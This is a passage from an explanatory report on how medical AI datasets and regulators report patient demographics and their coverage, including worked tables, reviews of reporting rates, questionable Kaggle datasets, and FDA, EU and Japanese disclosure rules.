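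A total score can also hide missing information about the patients in each data partition. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* reviewed AI programs that look for inflammation around dental implants on X-rays. The studies had a mean CLAIM compliance of 73.3%, and the best reached 82.5%, or 33 of 40 items. None reported demographic and clinical characteristics for each partition. Leaving out that one item lowers a study's score by only 2.5 percentage points, the same as failing to name its funder.

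These findings suggest that journals would gain more from asking for a specific table than from adding another checklist item. An author can tick "Yes" beside "how missing data were handled" and give a page number, and a busy editor may look no further. An empty cell in a column headed "patients with a value" is much easier to notice. Nobody seems to have tested this in a controlled comparison, so the case for a table rests on the practical point that it leaves less room for interpretation.

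### A composition table for an invented dataset

Suppose five hospitals have collected 10,000 photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 4,000 adults with diabetes. The dataset is for training models to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. Hospital A supplied 1,200 patients, B 1,000, C 800, D 600 and E 400. The dataset has one image each for 1,000 patients, two for 1,400, three for 800, four for 500 and six for 300. The table describes the patients.

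| Attribute | How obtained | Patients with a value | Coverage | Hospitals supplying it | Patients per category | Reasons for missing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at first photograph | Hospital record | 4,000 | 100% | All five | 18–39: 480; 40–64: 1,920; 65 or over: 1,600 | None missing |
| Sex | Hospital record | 3,960 | 99% | All five | Female: 1,782; male: 2,178 | Left blank: 40 |
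| Ethnicity | Self-report on a form | 1,760 | 44% | A (1,020), B (740) | White: 968; Asian: 352; Black: 264; another stated group: 176 | Not asked at C, D and E: 1,800; prefer not to say: 300; skipped: 140 |
| Years since diabetes diagnosis | Linked from a diabetes register | 3,000 | 75% | A (1,000), B (850), C (650), D (500) | Under 5: 900; 5–14: 1,350; 15 or more: 750 | E not linked to the register: 400; no match found: 600 |
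| Eye disease in any photograph | Graded by two of six ophthalmologists | 4,000 | 100% | All five | Present: 1,000; absent: 3,000 | None missing |

In each row, the categories add up to the number of patients with a value, and adding the missing values gives 4,000, so a reader can catch a misprint. People who chose "another stated group" answered the question, so they are counted among the 1,760, while those who preferred not to say are counted as missing.

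The ethnicity row contains all the numbers needed for the calculations in the earlier sections. Black patients are 15% of those with a recorded ethnicity and 6.6% of all patients, but their true share of the dataset could be anywhere from 6.6% to 62.6%. Because the table names the hospitals, a reader can also calculate the range for A and B alone, where 2,200 patients had the chance to answer. There the share is between 12% (264 of 2,200) and 32% (704 of 2,200). The table has no ethnicity information for C, D and E, so a paper should not quote the 15% for the whole dataset.

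The curator can use the reasons for missing values to decide what to do next. Three hospitals could raise coverage by adding a question to their forms, and linking hospital E to the diabetes register could supply up to 400 more values for length of illness.

Separate rows for each attribute do not show how many patients have both recorded. A developer who wants to compare ethnic groups among patients who have had diabetes for a long time needs both attributes for the same people. From the coverage figures alone, the number of patients with both could be as low as 760 (1,760 + 3,000 − 4,000) or as high as 1,760. The hospital counts narrow this range. At A, at least 820 of the 1,200 patients must have both values (1,020 + 1,000 − 1,200), and at most 1,000 can. At B, the limits are 590 and 740. The dataset therefore has between 1,410 and 1,740 patients with both. The curator can count them exactly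 and should add a row for any combination that users are likely to need.

A second table should give the counts for each partition, as TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM request. Here the curator has put 3,200 patients in the training data and 800 in the test data, keeping all of each patient's photographs in the same partition.

| Ethnicity | Training patients | Test patients | Test patients with eye disease |
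|---|---|---|---|
| White | 774 | 194 | 46 |
| Asian | 282 | 70 | 21 |
| Black | 211 | 53 | 16 |
| Another stated group | 141 | 35 | 12 |
| Unknown | 1,792 | 448 | 105 |
| Total | 3,200 | 800 | 200 |

The smallest count is 12, which is just above the limit in the Medicare and Medicaid rule.

A developer could see from this table that the dataset has too few Black patients with eye disease to measure accuracy reliably in that group. The test data include only 16, and measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140. Moving all 264 Black patients into the test data would raise the number to only about 80, assuming the same rate of disease (16 of 53). Some of the 1,800 patients at hospitals C, D and E may well be Black, but the developer cannot include them in the measurement until those hospitals ask patients their race.

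## How far health researchers report dataset composition

Few curators of health data use any of the five templates compared earlier. Heinke and colleagues searched for real datasets documented with one of them and found 260 documents for 254 datasets. Only 18 of the documents describe health data. Nobody knows how many public datasets of health data exist, so the share documented this way can't be calculated, but it is clearly small, since Alipour and colleagues found 54 public datasets of skin lesions alone.

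### How Heinke and colleagues counted the documents

The team searched in four ways. They looked for worked examples in the papers and websites that introduced the templates. They listed everything that had cited those papers by 18 March 2024 and kept the English-language journal articles that their university library could supply. A program then selected the articles that used a term such as "datasheet" at least twice, and people read those in full. In September 2024 the team searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for files containing questions from the templates. They also added documents they had found by chance. These searches produced 3,077 resources, of which the team screened 919 by hand.

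| Template | Documents found | For health data |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 176 | 11 |
| Data Card | 55 | 1 |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 24 | 4 |
| Healthsheet | 2 | 2 |
| Accountability documentation | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the rows | 257 | 18 |

The rows add up to 257, and Heinke and colleagues do not explain the other three documents. The Healthsheet count looks low, because Rostamzadeh and colleagues tried their template on three public datasets and AI-READI also has one. A few more Healthsheets would not change the conclusion.

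The search probably missed more than that, because machine learning researchers often publish datasets at conferences and the citation search kept only journal articles. It would also have missed a datasheet on a hospital's own website unless an article mentioned it. Heinke and colleagues chose to leave out the short dataset cards on Hugging Face, which they regard as quick summaries. Their search ended before the full STANDING Together recommendations appeared in December 2024, so it cannot show whether those recommendations have changed reporting.

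Citation counts make datasheets look much more widely used than they are. *Datasheets for Datasets* had 1,888 citations, and Heinke and colleagues could analyse 1,332 of the citing works. Only 64 (4.8%) contained or mentioned a datasheet for an actual dataset. Most people who cite the paper evidently do so to support the idea of documentation, without writing any. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) takes the high citation counts as evidence that datasheets are popular, but also cites studies that found such documents inconsistent and incomplete.

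A missing datasheet does not prove that the information is missing, because curators can describe a dataset well without a template, as Johnson and colleagues did for MIMIC-CXR. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked for the information itself, using a test sheet on the documentation of 100 popular datasets from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository. Instructions for using the data were the most common kind of information, while maintenance plans and the process that generated the data were very poorly documented. The sample was not specific to medicine, but Kaggle and UC Irvine host many of the health datasets that researchers reuse.

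### What a Healthsheet costs

Heinke and colleagues needed more than 15 people and over two months to finish the Healthsheet for their diabetes dataset, AI-READI, which combines several kinds of data. They do not give the hours worked, so each person could have spent a few days or several weeks on it. A Google team spent about 20 hours writing a Data Card for a set of biographies, but that dataset has no clinical measurements or patient consent forms to describe. Counting the people in each group is a small part of either job, because a program can do most of it.

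Heinke and colleagues surveyed 29 people, of whom five created health datasets, 14 used them to develop AI, and 10 did both. They recruited participants on social media, among people they knew, and at conferences, including one for the programme that funds AI-READI. The participants were therefore probably more familiar with dataset documents than most health researchers are, but only 62% had ever prepared or used one.

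The survey's figures on awareness are inconsistent. According to the paper, 86% of participants had heard of at least one template, but 90% had heard of the datasheet, which is impossible because the datasheet is one of the templates. The 90% also does not match the accompanying count of 27 out of 29, which is 93%.

The 15 people who created datasets gave 24 ratings of how easy a template would be to fill in. The most common answer was "neutral" (10), followed by "difficult" (6). The 24 people who used datasets gave 45 ratings of usefulness, of which 37 (82%) were "useful" or "very useful". Some people rated several templates, so these figures count ratings rather than people. The sample is too small to compare the templates, but the ratings suggest that the benefit of a document goes mostly to people who did not have to write it.

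### Datasheets written with the help of AI

AI-READI is one of four well-documented datasets for AI research that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds through its Bridge2AI programme. The other three are CM4AI (maps of cells), VOICE (recordings of voices linked to health information) and CHORUS (hospital data). Bridge2AI has converted the datasheet into a schema, a fixed set of named fields that software can read and check. If other projects adopted the schema, curators would no longer use different names for the same count. *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data* assesses the four datasets against a list of criteria and provides a worksheet that other projects can use to assess themselves.

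Bridge2AI's web pages are inconsistent about how many of its datasets have a full datasheet. *D4D Examples* lists "curated" datasheets for three projects and states that CHORUS does not have one yet. *Datasheets for Datasets Schema* and *D4D-Core Schema* both list one for all four projects. The pages may date from different months.

For a curated datasheet, an AI model extracts information from a project's documents, and experts check and refine the result. Bridge2AI has also published datasheets that GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 compiled automatically. Claude's settings remove randomness from its output, so running it twice on the same documents gives the same datasheet.

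A repeatable answer can still be wrong. Bridge2AI's *CHORUS (Claude Code Synthesized)* lists the dataset's instances as "PDF documents" and "GitHub repositories", which are probably the files the model was given to read. The instances in a hospital dataset should be patients, hospital stays or measurements, and this entry does not tell a reader how many patients there are. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may avoid the mistake. But no model can extract a count from project documents that do not contain it, so the software has to work on the data itself to report coverage.

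### Skin type in public image datasets

Missing attributes have been studied most in skin images. In 2022 Wen and colleagues reviewed public datasets of skin cancer images and found that about 2% of the images had a recorded skin type. Of those 2,436 images, 11 showed type V or VI, the two darkest. Skin type was unknown for the other 98%, so 11 is a minimum.

The newer list by Alipour and colleagues suggests that coverage has hardly changed. Three of its 54 datasets, Fitzpatrick17k, PAD-UFES-20 and DDI, include skin types. Together they have 18,162 labelled images, or 2.3% of the roughly 793,000 images in all 54. The total is approximate because some datasets overlap, three have only a minimum size listed and one has no size listed. Removing the obvious repeats raises the share to about 2.4%.

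The number of labelled images of dark skin has grown much more. Fitzpatrick17k alone has 2,168 images of skin types V and VI, or 13.5% of its labelled images, compared with 0.5% in the 2022 review. Only 635 of these are type VI, and PAD-UFES-20 has a single type VI image. A developer who wants to test a model on the darkest skin therefore depends heavily on Fitzpatrick17k, whose photographs have no patient identifiers.

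Alipour and colleagues also found that age is available in 19 of the 54 datasets (35%), sex in 18 (33%) and ethnicity in 17 (31%). These figures have some errors. Two entries in their list have 33,126 images and the same source, so they are almost certainly the same collection, but only one is marked as having ethnicity. SkinCon is marked as having no skin types, although Alipour and colleagues describe it elsewhere as a labelled dataset built from Fitzpatrick17k and DDI.

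A bigger limitation is that Alipour and colleagues counted datasets, marking each attribute as present or absent however many images had it. PAD-UFES-20 gets the same tick for skin type as Fitzpatrick17k, although its coverage is much lower. Wen and colleagues counted images, and a reader needs both numbers because a 35% share of datasets with age could cover most of the images or very few.

### Sex, age and ethnicity in published studies

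Three reviews have counted how often papers about medical AI describe their patients. D'Amiano, Cheunkarndee and colleagues examined 118 cancer studies from 2016 to 2021 (*Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*, 2025). Chen, Geevarghese and colleagues covered 37 studies that tested 27 eye disease models on new patients, and looked up how each model was trained (*Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology*, 2024). Walston and colleagues collected 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products.

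| Review | Age | Sex | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Amiano: cancer studies | 69 of 118 (58%) | 60 of 118 (51%) | 6 of 118 (5%) |
| Chen: training data of eye models | 7 of 27 (26%) | 7 of 27 (26%) | 2 of 27 (7%) |
| Chen: clinical tests of those models | 29 of 37 (78%) | 28 of 37 (76%) | 9 of 37 (24%) |
| Walston: radiology products | 79 of 545 (14%) | 366 of 453 (81%) | 45 of 545 (8%) |

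Race or ethnicity is the least reported characteristic in every row. The other columns are harder to compare because the reviews used different rules. Walston and colleagues counted a study as reporting age only if it gave the number of patients in at least two age groups, so an average age did not count. That probably explains most of the difference between their 14% and the 58% for cancer studies. They also left out 92 studies of body parts such as the breast and prostate when calculating the figure for sex. D'Amiano and colleagues did not exclude such studies, and some of the cancer studies that did not report sex may have had patients of only one sex.

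Chen and colleagues found that researchers describe the patients in a clinical test about three times as often as the patients in the training data. Doctors who want to know whether a model was tested on people like their own patients therefore have a reasonable chance of finding the test patients' ages and sexes, but will seldom learn whom the model was trained on. Chen and colleagues also searched earlier papers about each model, and in some cases its website, so the missing information was not simply in another publication.

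Two of the six cancer studies that reported race used only the categories "White" and "non-White". The six studies included 15,369 patients, of whom 1,868 (12.2%) were non-White. The two studies supplied 780 of these 1,868, and their papers don't show whether those 780 people were Black, Asian, Hispanic or from another group. The number of studies with more than two categories is three in the review's abstract but four in its text and table.

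None of the three reviews recorded whether papers stated how many patients had an unknown value. A paper that gave the sex of half its patients and did not mention the rest would have counted as reporting sex. The percentages in the table are therefore upper limits on the share of papers that reported enough for a reader to calculate coverage.

#### Results for each group

Walston and colleagues also checked whether studies reported how well a product worked for each group. Of the 545 studies, 392 gave patient numbers by sex, age or race, and 83 gave results for at least one such group. Six of the 83 did not report how many patients were in the group, so 77 of the 545 (14%) gave both results and patient numbers for a group.

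Reporting on individual attributes was worse. Only 59 studies reported results by sex, although 366 reported the number of men and women. Results by age were reported in 67 studies, but 27 of those did not give the number of patients in each age group, so readers cannot judge how precise the results are. Eight studies gave both patient numbers and results by race or ethnicity. Twelve of the 45 studies that reported race acknowledged that most of their patients came from one group, which would have made a comparison difficult.

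Lunit Insight CXR, the chest X-ray program with the most studies, did better than average, with 16 of its 34 studies reporting results for at least one group. But 135 of the 252 products had only one study each, so if that study omitted these results, no other study could supply them.

*A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, appraised ten studies in detail and found that none included a subgroup or fairness analysis.

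#### Whether reporting has improved

Walston and colleagues found no evidence that newer studies were more likely to give results by group. The odds of reporting such results (the number of studies that did divided by the number that did not) rose by a factor of 1.039 per publication year (95% confidence interval 0.959 to 1.127). Over ten years, the lower end of that interval would mean that the odds fell by a third, and the upper end that they more than tripled, so the data are consistent with either a real improvement or a decline.

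The odds of reporting patient numbers for any attribute rose by a factor of 1.065 a year (P = 0.030), a rate that would nearly double the odds in a decade. Most of the improvement seems to come from age, for which the odds rose by a factor of 1.132 a year (P = 0.014). The odds for race or ethnicity changed by a factor of 0.939 a year, but this fall was not statistically significant.

A single author designed the review and selected the studies, and it covers only published work, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The review is also too early to show the effect of recent guidelines. TRIPOD+AI came out in 2024, and Walston and colleagues ran their search on 29 November of that year, shortly before the full STANDING Together paper came out. The other two reviews stop in 2021 and January 2022.

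### Patients who may not exist

All of the figures so far assume that a dataset describes real people. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, investigated two popular Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, and it is unclear whether either does. They checked the information about each dataset against nine TRIPOD+AI items on *provenance*, meaning where data came from and how they were collected. The datasets met none of the nine, according to Gibson's university, the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026).

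Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that built prediction models on these datasets. They found evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice. A medical device patent cited one, and 86 review articles cited the studies.

Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) describes two datasets that made a team suspicious because they had thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unusual for hospital data. A composition table for either dataset would have looked excellent, with nearly complete coverage for every attribute. Coverage close to 100% is reassuring only if the curator can explain how staff obtained the values.

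The papers gave conflicting accounts of where the stroke data came from. Two mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, one the World Health Organization, one clinical volunteers, and one health records from the consultancy McKinsey. When Gibson and co-author Barnett publicly questioned one paper, its corresponding author replied that 25 other articles had used the same data. Those articles don't show where the data came from, because their authors had downloaded the same file.

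Retraction Watch also reports on a Kaggle collection of photographs that supposedly show people who have had a stroke. Its creator describes it as 1,024 images of "different patients". Gibson and Barnett found several pictures of Sylvester Stallone and George Clooney in it, often duplicated, along with children and people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by a stroke. A study in *Scientific Reports* used the collection to train a stroke detector. Looking through the images would have shown that the stated number of patients was wrong.

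These two datasets cannot show how common the problem is, because Gibson and colleagues chose them for being widely used and poorly documented. Gibson told The Medical Republic (*AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*) that a follow-up study will estimate how many prediction models rely on data of unknown origin.

Heavy reuse of a dataset causes problems even when the data are genuine. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies, found that 60 of them (36%) had used the same 400 cases from the UC Irvine repository or a copy. Adding up the sample sizes of those 60 studies would give 24,000 patients, when there are at most 400. All 60 studies were about recognising existing kidney disease rather than predicting who would develop it, because the dataset does not follow patients over time.

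A recent checklist called TRAM-AI addresses the more basic question of whether a public imaging dataset works at all once downloaded. According to *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (Yesil, 2026), a panel of 33 experts agreed on 14 items, and the researchers tried them on ten datasets. Nine linked each image to a patient, but only three had a standard file showing which images belong to the training and test data, and only one offered an automatic check for damaged files.

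Yesil concludes that developers cannot reliably split such data without a standard file. But if the images are linked to patients, developers can make their own split and keep each patient's images together. Their results are then not comparable with those of teams that used a different split, because the models are tested on different people. The link to patients is the checklist item that matters for composition. It is encouraging that nine of the ten datasets have it, but the checklist does not cover age, sex or ethnicity, and ten datasets are a very small sample.

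### Why so much is missing

Heinke and colleagues believe that dataset documents are little used because of a lack of rewards, the labour involved, weak enforcement, and a research culture that values speed. However, their survey asked how difficult the templates were, not why people had never written one. In *From Reflection to Repair*, a review of documentation tools, Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026) also observe that little is known about the motivations involved. One way to judge these explanations is to compare them with what is missing.

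Some values are missing because nobody collected them, which plausibly explains the low figures on race and ethnicity, particularly in countries that restrict their collection. It is a poor explanation for sex, which hospitals record for nearly every patient. In Walston's review, 87 of the 453 studies in which sex was relevant did not give the numbers of men and women. Another 307 gave the numbers but no results by sex, although the researchers must have had each patient's sex on file to count them.

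Walston and colleagues argue that because patients may decline to disclose personal information, recommending more rigorous data collection is impractical and unhelpful. That is a fair point about patients who refuse, but it does not apply to hospitals that never ask. They suggest labelling the unknown values clearly and testing the product on a second, benchmark dataset in which the attributes are known. Such a test could reveal that a product works less well for one group, but it would not show how the product performs for that group at the local hospital, where the scanners and the patients may differ.

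The work involved is a good explanation for the shortage of Healthsheets, since two months of work by 15 people is a lot for a small research group. It does not explain why a paper omits a table showing the numbers of men and women, which takes minutes to make. Researchers with small samples may leave out results by group because they consider them too imprecise to publish, but others could still pool those results, as with the small tuberculosis datasets.

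The lack of reward fits more of the evidence. Heinke and colleagues know of no career or funding benefit from documenting a dataset well. Kaggle does give users rankings and badges, but for uploading popular datasets, and Barnett believes some users put these on their CVs. Walston and colleagues say that leading journals prefer novel work to studies that check an existing product. Authors also leave out whatever seems irrelevant to their hypothesis, so a team that expects no difference between men and women may not look for one.

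Studies paid for by the manufacturer had almost the same odds of reporting results by group as other studies (odds ratio 1.01). The confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 1.92, however, so sponsorship could have halved the odds or nearly doubled them.

There are plenty of reporting rules, but enforcement is weak. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* reviews 16 publications that present or update guidance for this specialty, eight of them covering AI in medical imaging generally. The platforms leave documentation to their users. A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the company relies on the community to report where data came from, and that the two datasets do not break its terms of service. Kaggle also maintains that synthetic data are legitimate for benchmarking and are not meant as evidence for medical decisions. This policy is reasonable for a site where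 people practise programming, but it protects patients only if each dataset's page clearly states that the data are synthetic.

Two cases suggest that outside pressure works. Bridge2AI's funder wanted well-documented data from the start, and its four projects have datasheets. These projects had generous support, so they are weak evidence about ordinary research groups, but they show that the work is feasible when somebody pays for it. In response to Gibson's complaints, journals had retracted seven of the articles based on the two Kaggle datasets by July 2026. According to the notices for three of them, all in *Scientific Reports*, the authors could not provide information about the origin or accuracy of the data, which an editor could have requested before publication.

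## What device and health software regulators ask for

Unlike a journal, a regulator can keep a product off the market. Four sets of rules in the United States and the European Union cover the data behind medical AI, but none explicitly requires a company to state how many patients had a recorded value for each attribute.

| Rules | What they ask about composition | Count for each attribute? | Who can read the answer | Status |
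|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Sample size and demographic distributions | No | FDA reviewers; the public gets a summary | Still a draft in October 2026 |
| US certification rule for health record software | How representative the training data are | No | Users of the software | Applied from January 2025; proposal to remove this part in December 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Representative data, with datasheets on their main characteristics | No | Authorities and device assessors | Adopted in 2024; does not yet apply to medical devices |
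| European Health Data Space | A description of each dataset in a public catalogue | Not in the law itself | Anyone | In force since 2025; most rules on reusing data apply from 2029 |

### The FDA's draft guidance

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company sends the FDA a detailed submission, but the public can usually read only a summary. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what to include in the submission and the summary.

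The FDA missed its target of publishing the draft guidance by September 2024 and released it on 7 January 2025, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). NSF, a testing and certification organisation, lists the final version among the FDA's lower priorities for the 2026 fiscal year. On 2 October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the guidance had become a top priority for the next 12 months. Even the final version will only make recommendations, so a company could leave out a figure and argue that the FDA doesn't need it.

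The FDA recommends that a device's label give the "sample size" and "demographic distributions" of the data used to develop the model. Its list for the test data includes the sample size but not the demographic distributions. The label should also explain how well the device performs in important subgroups, so a doctor could learn its sensitivity in women without learning how many women were in the test data.

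In the submission, companies should describe patients' age, sex, race, ethnicity and other relevant characteristics "when available", show how the data are distributed across them, report results by subgroup, and explain how they handled missing data. If a characteristic is unavailable, they should explain why and justify using the data without it. If they cannot analyse demographic subgroups at all, they should also explain how they have controlled the resulting risk.

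Like the Healthsheet, these requests leave a gap when a characteristic is recorded for only some people. The draft asks for an explanation when characteristics "were not available", which would not clearly cover sex in a dataset like SCIN, where about half of the contributors gave theirs. A reviewer might ask about the other half, but the draft does not tell the company to report them.

The FDA does ask for other counts. If clinicians decided which patients had the disease, the company should report how many clinicians took part. A clinical study should account for everyone who enrolled. The draft suggests that testing at three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, because one hospital is seldom enough to show that the data represent the intended patients. A column for the number of patients with a recorded value would be a small addition.

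The FDA recommends that a company's public summary give the size and source of the training and test data, and the demographic characteristics of the patients in each. The summary should also describe the people the device is meant for, which would let readers compare them with the patients in the data. The company may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

### The FDA's worked example

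The draft includes a sample summary for an invented device that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". The test data cover 25,000 patients, 5,000 of whom have the disease. The summary gives each racial group's percentage but not its count. The middle columns of this table are calculated from those percentages, assuming that 20% of each group has the disease, as in the whole sample.

| Group | Share of patients | Patients | Patients with the disease | Sensitivity in the example |
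|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.5% | 18,875 | 3,775 | 85.3% |
| Black or African American | 13.6% | 3,400 | 680 | 82.9% |
| Asian | 6.3% | 1,575 | 315 | 83.9% |
| Two or more races | 3.0% | 750 | 150 | 84.1% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.3% | 325 | 65 | 81.6% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.3% | 75 | 15 | 83.6% |

The last sensitivity, 83.6%, is impossible with about 15 cases, because finding 12 of 15 gives 80.0% and finding 13 gives 86.7%. It takes at least 55 cases to produce 83.6%, which would mean that nearly three quarters of the 75 patients had the disease. The FDA made these figures up, so the error harms nobody, but a column of counts would have made it easy to notice.

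The FDA recommends a confidence interval for every result, although the example has only placeholders for the subgroups. In a real summary, the 95% interval for 13 of 15 would run from about 62% to 96%, wide enough for readers to tell that the group was small even without a count.

The example's coverage is 100% only because the study excluded patients with no recorded age or race. The summary does not report how many it excluded, so the 25,000 could be nearly all of the eligible patients or half of them. Hospitals would presumably use the device on patients with no recorded race, and the test provides no results for them.

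The example also leaves out results by sex, which the guidance lists among the subgroups to analyse, though it gives them by race, age, hospital and recording device. The shares of the five hospitals add up to 101%. The training data came from "Hospital A" and "Hospital B", and the test hospitals are labelled A to E, so a reader can't tell whether hospitals A and B are the same in both sets. Under the guidance, companies should name sites consistently to prevent this confusion. These details matter because companies may copy the example, as Google's teams copied finished data cards.

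### US rules for health record software

The US government also certifies electronic health record software. A rule known as HTI-1 requires certified software that comes with a predictive tool, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, to give users information about that tool. The rule lists 31 pieces of information, which it calls *source attributes*, for these tools. It applied from January 2025.

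One source attribute describes how representative the training data are, by characteristics such as race, ethnicity, sex and date of birth. It must cover at least the characteristics that the tool uses to make predictions. A company whose tool does not use ethnicity could therefore leave it out, as authors can under TRIPOD+AI. A company that does describe ethnicity can do so in one sentence, and does not have to report how many patients had a known ethnicity.

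Other source attributes cover who was included in the training data and how fair the predictions were in the test data. A developer who has compared results between groups must already have counted the people in each group, so reporting those counts would take little extra work.

In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing the source attributes as part of HTI-5, a deregulatory package. The public could comment until February 2026, and the government may have made the change final since then. Removing the attributes would eliminate few denominators, because the rule never required any, but the software would no longer have to show users a description of the patients it was trained on.

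### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Training, validation and test data for such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the intended purpose. The company must also check the data for possible biases and gaps.

The EU AI Act requires technical documentation to include, where relevant, datasheets that describe the origin, scope and main characteristics of the training data and how the company selected and labelled them. The Act does not define the term "datasheet" or refer to the template by Gebru and colleagues. A company that used that template could still leave out the denominators.

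The requirement for representative data may prove more useful. If a company knows the sex of only half its patients, an authority can reasonably ask how it established that the data represent men and women. The company must also document the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom it is meant to be used, which requires knowing who belongs to each group. The Act therefore gives an authority grounds to demand the counts, but does not require a company to provide them unasked.

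The public would not see the answers, because the documentation is for national authorities and *notified bodies*, the organisations that assess devices in the EU. Hospitals receive instructions for use, which have to describe the datasets only where appropriate.

Under the original timetable, these duties would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that would fill in the details were not ready. On either timetable, AI systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices do not yet have to comply. The standards, when finished, could specify a table of counts.

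### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation covers datasets rather than products. It will let researchers and companies apply to use health data held by hospitals, registries and others across the EU. The regulation came into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on reusing data apply from March 2029.

Data holders will have to describe the source, scope and main characteristics of each dataset to a national body, which will publish the descriptions in a catalogue that software can search. The law also creates a quality label, which is compulsory for data collected with public funding. The label covers the data's completeness, the population included and, where applicable, how representative the sample is.

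"Completeness" could still mean one figure for a whole dataset, as in the compulsory part of the first nutrition label.

A pilot project developed HealthDCAT-AP, a format for the catalogue. It has separate fields for the number of records and the number of individuals, so an entry for SCIN could give both 10,408 images and 5,033 contributors. It also has fields for the typical minimum and maximum age and a text field for population coverage, but no dedicated field for the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is known.

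The regulation gives the Commission until March 2027 to decide the minimum contents of a dataset description. If these included the number of people with a recorded value for each main attribute, a developer could search for datasets that record ethnicity for enough people before applying for access, which may take months. Data holders would calculate the figures from data they already have, so introducing the requirement here would probably take the least work.

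### What companies have disclosed

Two reviews examined the public summaries of almost the same set of FDA-authorised devices, covering 1995 to 2023. The first, of 692 devices, found that 3.6% of summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity and 81.6% did not report age. The second, of 691 devices, found that 95.5% gave no demographic information.

These results seem to conflict. If 81.6% of the summaries omitted age, about 127 gave it, yet the second review found demographic information in only 31. The second review probably counted only race and ethnicity as demographic information. Its table sorts all 31 devices by their share of patients from racial or ethnic minorities, and 31 is close to the 25 or so summaries in which the first review found race or ethnicity. The second review also found 49 summaries with results by sex, so more than 31 must have recorded some characteristic of their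 patients. The 95.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often companies omit age or sex.

The 691-device review also uses different denominators for two percentages in the same sentence of its abstract. It reports that 6 devices (1.6%) had data from randomised trials and 53 (7.7%) had data from prospective studies, which collect data after the study has begun. The first percentage is a share of the 368 devices whose summaries described a study design, and the second is a share of all 691.

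| Finding | Devices | Percentage in the review | Denominator | Share of all 691 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 6 | 1.6% | 368 with a study design | 0.9% |
| Prospective data | 53 | 7.7% | 691 | 7.7% |
| Results by sex | 49 | 81.7% | 60 with results for any subgroup | 7.1% |
| Results by age | 37 | 61.7% | 60 with results for any subgroup | 5.4% |
| Results by race or ethnicity | 17 | 28.3% | 60 with results for any subgroup | 2.5% |

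A reader who applied 1.6% to all 691 devices would get 11 randomised trials instead of 6. The last three rows could be more misleading, since a reader might take 81.7% to mean that most devices had results by sex. The review prints the counts, so readers can find the correct denominators and spot a misprint. A summary box lists 385 devices (53.3%) with no training sample size, while the abstract lists 368 (53.3%), and only 368 is 53.3% of 691.

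*Study* (Hayes, 2025), a news article on research into 903 devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024, reports that 28.7% of clinical performance studies had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% had information on age subgroups. Those percentages represent 145 and 117 of the 505 devices that had such a study, or 16.1% and 13.0% of all 903 devices. The shares of the 505 describe how well companies report the studies they did, while the shares of the 903 describe how often a buyer will find the information. It is unclear whether "information on sex subgroups" means the number of women or the device's results for them.

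Newer devices may be better documented. The reviews of 691 and 692 devices cover only about half of the 1,357 that Lunde (2026) counted as authorised by December 2025. However, Lunde describes the studies of these devices as having limited subgroup analyses, which does not suggest much progress. Many of the devices in Lunde's count were authorised before the draft guidance came out in January 2025, so the count is little evidence of whether the draft has changed anything.

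All of these figures describe public documents. The FDA's reviewers may have seen tables that the companies did not publish, so a missing figure does not prove that nobody checked the device on women or Black patients. But doctors and hospitals have only the public documents. A review of 24 FDA-authorised devices for dementia found no public information on the training or validation data for half of them.

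#### Package inserts in Japan

Reporting is no better in Japan, where a device's package insert is the official source of information for doctors. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that the Japanese regulator had approved by the end of 2024. None gave the age, sex and nationality or ethnicity of the patients used to test the software, and none broke down results by any of these.

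Kikuchi and colleagues report that 16 of the 20 programs gave only the number of cases. For one of the 16, a program that looks for bulging blood vessels in the brain, their table lists no number for the test of the software by itself. The other four programs each gave one fact about the patients. Three named a country, and the fourth, which checks fetal hearts, identified the patients as fetuses.

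The three countries were Japan, Taiwan and the United States. The American data came from 232 cases used to test a program that finds lung nodules on CT scans. The insert lists the patients' country but not their ages or how many were women, so a Japanese doctor cannot tell how closely they resemble the patients in a Japanese clinic.

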